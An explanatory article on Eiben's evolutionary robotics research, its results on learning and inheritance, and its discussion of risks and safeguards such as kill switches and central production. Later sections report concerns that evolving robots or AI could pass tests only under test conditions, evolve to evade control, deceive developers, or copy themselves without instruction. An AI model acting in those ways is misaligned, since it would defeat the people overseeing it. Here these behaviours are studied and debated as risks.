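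The measured benefit of learning depends on whether robots are compared after the same number of generations or the same number of trials. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2025), de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen of the University of Oslo evolved simulated robots to cross rough ground. After 166 generations, the best robots scored 12.77 for distance with learning and 8.81 without. But each learning robot had 30 trials, while each of the others had one. When the researchers compared the groups at the same total number of trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Giving the non-learners 500 learning trials at the end also raised their score to 11.10, closing more than half the gap.

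Building a real robot's body takes longer than testing it, though, so it makes more sense to compare results per body. This makes the case for learning stronger in an EvoSphere than in a simulation, but learning does not solve everything even there. Le Goff and Hart (2021) found in *On the challenges of jointly optimising robot morphology and control* that evolution still settled too early on mediocre body plans, whether the learning method was weak or strong.

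Researchers who evolve robots can choose whether children inherit what their parents learned. If a robot is born with a leg speed of 2 and learns that 5 works better, its child starts from about 2 under Darwinian inheritance and about 5 under Lamarckian inheritance. Lamarckian inheritance is easy to arrange in robots because a program can copy the learned settings into the genotype.

*Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), a study from Eiben's group, gave each child a body from two parents but a brain from only the better one, with some mutation. Earlier trials had shown that this produced fitter robots than mixing the parents' brains. The result is surprising given that Eiben argued throughout the 1990s for using more than two parents, but a mixture of two brains may not suit any body. *A Comparative Study of Brain Reproduction Methods for Morphologically Evolving Robots* (2023) directly compared the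 two ways of inheriting a brain.

In 2019 and 2023, Eiben's group found that Lamarckian inheritance improved robot evolution, and in 2025 the group reported that it also helped when flat ground turned rugged. The 2025 result conflicted with older work outside robotics, in which Lamarckian inheritance lost its advantage in rapidly changing environments. The Oslo researchers tested a possible explanation in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026). They evolved simulated soft robots for 100 generations, with 100 robots per generation and 50 learning trials per robot, and repeated each setting 20 times.

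Lamarckian inheritance helped on rugged ground however much the terrain changed, because a good gait still worked. It was harmful when the robots had to go right in one generation and left in the next, because children inherited a gait for the wrong direction. Adding a sensor that showed the required direction made it helpful again. Lamarckian inheritance was therefore harmful only when the changes demanded conflicting behaviour and the robots could not detect them. This supports the findings from Eiben's group but limits how far they apply.

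The Oslo tests are not fully independent of Eiben. Their lead author, Ege de Bruin, had written *A Multi-Brain Approach for Multi-Tasking in Evolvable Robots* (2023) with him at VU, and Kyrre Glette had co-written the 2019 Lamarckian study.

Eiben's group has also asked whether robots should be able to reproduce while they are still learning, most recently in a 2025 paper. According to his 2022 slides, letting newborns reproduce protects a promising new body from being crowded out by established robots before it has learned to move, but making them wait, as the Triangle of Life does, protects the population from poor genes. The 2026 hexacopter study extended the group's methods from ground robots to flying ones.

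### The breeding farm forecast

Eiben told Rijcken that robot breeding farms could exist within five years, given enough resources. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2021 or 2022, because he spoke of ARE as still running and already expected it to fall short. His slides of 24 October 2022 also forecast a first real EvoSphere and breeding farms, relying heavily on people, in under five years. They put semi-autonomous EvoSpheres 5 to 15 years away, and robot colonies for exploration or mining more than 15 years away.

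The forecast's first deadline, counted from the date of the slides, is October 2027, and it looks unlikely to be met. The closest thing to a farm so far is ARE's combination of a RoboFab, a small physical population and a larger simulated one. The group's later work on inheritance has improved the methods a farm would use, but it has not produced a line of physical robots bred over many generations.

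The schedule did depend on money, however. Even if the four more years of funding Eiben wanted had begun the day ARE ended, they would have lasted until December 2026. If there is no farm by the deadline, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was an overoptimistic schedule or a lack of funds.

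## What does he say about the risks of robot evolution?

Eiben has warned about runaway evolution for as long as he has promoted the Evolution of Things. In their 2012 position paper, he and his colleagues used "runaway evolution" to mean uncontrolled population growth, possibly with new and unwanted features. One remedy was to confine experiments to sealed facilities, as biologists do with dangerous germs. But that would rule out robots meant to work in people's homes or inside their bodies, so for these they wanted a kill switch.

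Eiben discusses these risks most fully in *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), which he wrote with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. They accepted that their concerns might seem far-fetched. There is still no self-sustaining population of evolving robots, so their examples are analogies and thought experiments.

### Why second-order engineering weakens control

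An engineer who designs a car chooses its parts and can usually explain why each one is there. In second-order engineering, people's influence on the robot is indirect and partly a matter of chance. Eiben and his co-authors gave two reasons why this is dangerous.

The first risk is waste, because evolution gets its successes by producing large numbers of failures. Software can delete a failed design, but a failed robot is a physical machine that can move around. The more arbitrary bodies a system builds, the more likely it is to build a harmful one by accident.

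The second risk is unpredictability. Large evolutionary changes often happen when an existing feature takes on a new function. A gripper that evolved for collecting soil samples might also be good at opening doors, and engineers who had tested it only on soil would not know.

Eiben and his co-authors also compared their concerns with those about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many readers think superintelligence is implausible or a long way off. Evolving robots would not need it to be dangerous, because a machine with a body can do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal. Ants and wasps are not very clever individually, but they achieve a lot through numbers and cooperation.

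### The three risks

Eiben and his co-authors traced one risk to each of three aspects of evolution: reproduction, selection and the emergence of new features.

Multiplication risk is the risk that robots could reproduce quickly and use up the space, energy or raw materials of an area, including its air or water. Eiben and his co-authors compared this to a plague of locusts, which can cause a famine even though no single insect matters.

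The risk of maladaptation arises because selection favours whatever works, regardless of side effects. Robots might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme case, they might hurt people who got in their way.

The risk of domination comes from emergence. Robots might become superior to people intellectually, physically or "emotionally", in the sense of being stable and consistent. They could then arrange people's lives, much as a parent decides where a child may go. People would lose some autonomy, even if nobody was hurt.

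Maladaptation is the most credible of the three risks, because evolutionary algorithms already surprise their designers in software. Multiplication is harder to imagine at present, because robots need motors, batteries and computer chips to make more robots, whereas locusts need only plants to make more locusts. Domination is the most speculative, since Eiben and his co-authors acknowledge that nothing selects for it directly.

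### Building robots in only one place

Eiben's main safeguard is to allow only a central unit, such as the EvoSphere's fabricator, to produce robots. He told Rijcken that he rejects robotic versions of egg-laying, pregnancy and cell division, because they would let robots reproduce anywhere, with no way to stop them. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, he and Nitschke wrote that nobody should set up a physically evolving robot system without an emergency switch. The central unit provides one, because shutting it down stops all births. Robots could still choose their own mates.

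The safeguard works best against multiplication. If a unit builds ten robots a day and each lasts 100 days, the population can never exceed 1,000. If someone turns the unit off, the last robot stops working within 100 days. If ten robots could copy themselves once a month, there would be more than 40,000 after a year, and people would have to find every one to stop them.

Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the unit. The 2021 paper called this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and considered it very unlikely. To prevent it, the paper proposed controlling the supply of some ingredient that robots need. That is fairly easy while no 3D printer can produce a complete robot with its motors and chips. But Eiben and Nitschke expected printers to be able to do this within about a decade, which would make robots easier to breed and the supply harder to control.

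The switch does much less against maladaptation. Eiben conceded to Rijcken that existing robots might not "drop down 'dead' immediately" when production stopped. If robots have started cutting up tyres, turning off the unit stops them from reproducing, but they can carry on until they wear out or someone catches them. The 2012 paper had considered a broader kind of switch, mentioning suicide genes and programmed cell death, which biologists can use to make engineered cells destroy themselves. An equivalent inside every robot would stop those already at work, provided evolution could not disable it.

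Staff at the central unit could also screen robots before release, destroying any new genotype that failed a safety test and then testing the newborn robots. But screening has to be extremely good. Suppose the unit builds 3,650 robots a year, one in 100 is dangerous, and the tests catch 99% of the dangerous ones. One dangerous robot then gets out roughly every three years. If the dangerous trait also makes the robot better at its task, it will have more children, and they may inherit whatever got it past the tests. The 2021 authors expected something like this, and said people would have to keep adjusting their controls, as in an arms race between two species.

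The safeguard is weakest against domination, because robots that people already rely on would keep their influence after production stopped, and people might not be willing to press the switch. The authors worried that people would grow fond of robots with big eyes or appealing sounds and gestures. Someone might give such a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to shut down its whole "species". The robot would not need to plan this, because selection will favour appeal if people protect appealing robots more often.

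The authors proposed two further measures, both taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence. One is to use detailed data from the robots to predict how they will evolve. The authors admitted that this was not possible in 2021, but noted that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Since robots might evolve to stop sharing their data, each would carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

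The other approach is to give robots safe values, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the unit. But in an evolving population those values can change like any other feature, so somebody would have to check that every newborn robot still had them.

### Who is responsible?

A driver controls a car directly, through the steering wheel. Evolving robots have no steering wheel, so Eiben and his co-authors aimed for what ethicists call meaningful human control. This can be indirect, as long as it allows people to take responsibility for what happens. They used an account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions:

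- Tracking: the system behaves in line with human values and interests.
- Tracing: its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally.

They added monitoring to these. People should be able to track robot evolution as it happens, the way they track a parcel.

Without such control, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a serious risk of harm for which someone should be held responsible, but it isn't obvious who. Suppose a thirtieth-generation robot knocks down a wall. Nobody designed that robot. The engineers who programmed mutation did not choose the mutations that produced it, and the staff of the central unit may have carried out every test correctly.

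Eiben and his co-authors thought a central unit and good predictions would do much to meet the tracking condition. They thought nobody could yet meet the tracing condition, because nobody understands well enough how evolution would unfold in such a system. Complete records of every robot's ancestry would help investigators find where a trait arose, but would not show that anyone could have foreseen it. They left open how far designers are responsible for effects that appear several generations later.

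A law could make the operator liable for every robot the unit builds. That would settle who pays for the damaged wall, but not whether anyone understood the process well enough to prevent the damage. Eiben and his co-authors cared about prevention as much as blame, and wanted people to know beforehand who has to take which precautions.

### Limiting evolution without disabling it

Eiben told Rijcken that people must develop the science to keep evolution within ethical limits. He then asked how to limit evolutionary processes without disabling them, and said he had no answer.

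Evolution is both useful and dangerous because it can produce designs no human engineer would have thought of. The 2012 paper listed this originality among the main benefits of evolving physical objects, but also warned that it could help a population get around its kill switch. A rule that excludes dangerous robots may also exclude good ones. For instance, a weight limit might stop a rainforest robot from crushing young trees, but also rule out the only design that can climb over a fallen trunk. Engineers who ban only known dangers will miss the others, but allowing only designs known to be safe would leave little room for new ones.

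Breeding farms avoid part of this problem, because people stop evolution once they have a good robot. The 2012 paper called the ability to do this a "freeze switch". Copies of that robot may still behave badly, but they do not go on evolving.

Eiben's longer-term plans need evolution to continue. He described to Rijcken a colony of robots on another planet that would adapt to its surroundings without human direction and might later build houses for people. He said fundamental ethical questions had to be addressed first. Such a colony would have few people nearby to harm, at least at first, but nobody would be there to turn off its production unit.

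He is clearer about when to deal with the risks. He told Rijcken that developers must address them from the beginning because it will be too late once problems occur. This argument is strongest for central production, which a designer can choose before building the first robot but nobody can easily impose on a population that already reproduces by itself. Central production also adds almost no burden today, since projects such as ARE need a machine to build their robots anyway. It would be harder to maintain if robots that reproduce on their own became cheaper or more useful.

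### Morality and consciousness

Eiben told Rijcken that people could call a robot moral if its actions match human moral standards, whatever mechanism produces those actions. He considers moral behaviour in robots both desirable and possible to design. He said he could not tell whether robots will or could have consciousness.

The behavioural standard is practical because inspectors can observe what a robot does. But it fits poorly with his warnings about evolution, because a population that has to pass a test of good behaviour may evolve to behave well only under test conditions. Inspectors would then also need to know something about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

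In the 2021 paper, Eiben and his co-authors also considered whether people might owe something to the robots. They argued that people could come to see evolving robots as a form of life, because the robots would reproduce and would be products of evolution, not just of human design. People might then feel obligations towards a robot population, as many do towards whales or dogs, and might regard using the kill switch as killing. They noted that this could limit how far people were willing to control the robots.

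These reasons explain why people might feel such obligations, but they don't show that people would be right to feel them. Bacteria also reproduce and evolve, yet few people object to killing them with antibiotics. The comparison with whales and dogs is persuasive mainly because those animals can suffer, and whether a robot could suffer depends largely on the question about consciousness that Eiben left open.

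### The 2026 exchange on "evolvable AI"

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, made a similar argument about AI in general. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself and control erodes. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warned that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also saw a risk in breeding, because farmers have mostly made animals easier to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving them. Their main remedy resembles Eiben's in keeping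 reproduction under central human control. But they required that control to be complete, which is harder to achieve with software because a program can be copied without a factory.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that people breed AI much as they breed domestic animals. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argued that companies and customers select for obedient, helpful systems, and that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak, since a chess program can only choose moves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that testing only a system's behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures, and that some AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that dog breeders also judged only what they could see, but he supported a ban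 on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how close the danger is. None of the eight references in *Reply to Boudry* is to Eiben, neither of Boudry's essays mentions him, and there is no sign that he took part in the exchange.

Eiben's most recent known statement on risk is his January 2024 chapter with Nitschke, which recommends central production and an emergency switch. Later public statements by him on AI risk or regulation are hard to find, and there may be none.
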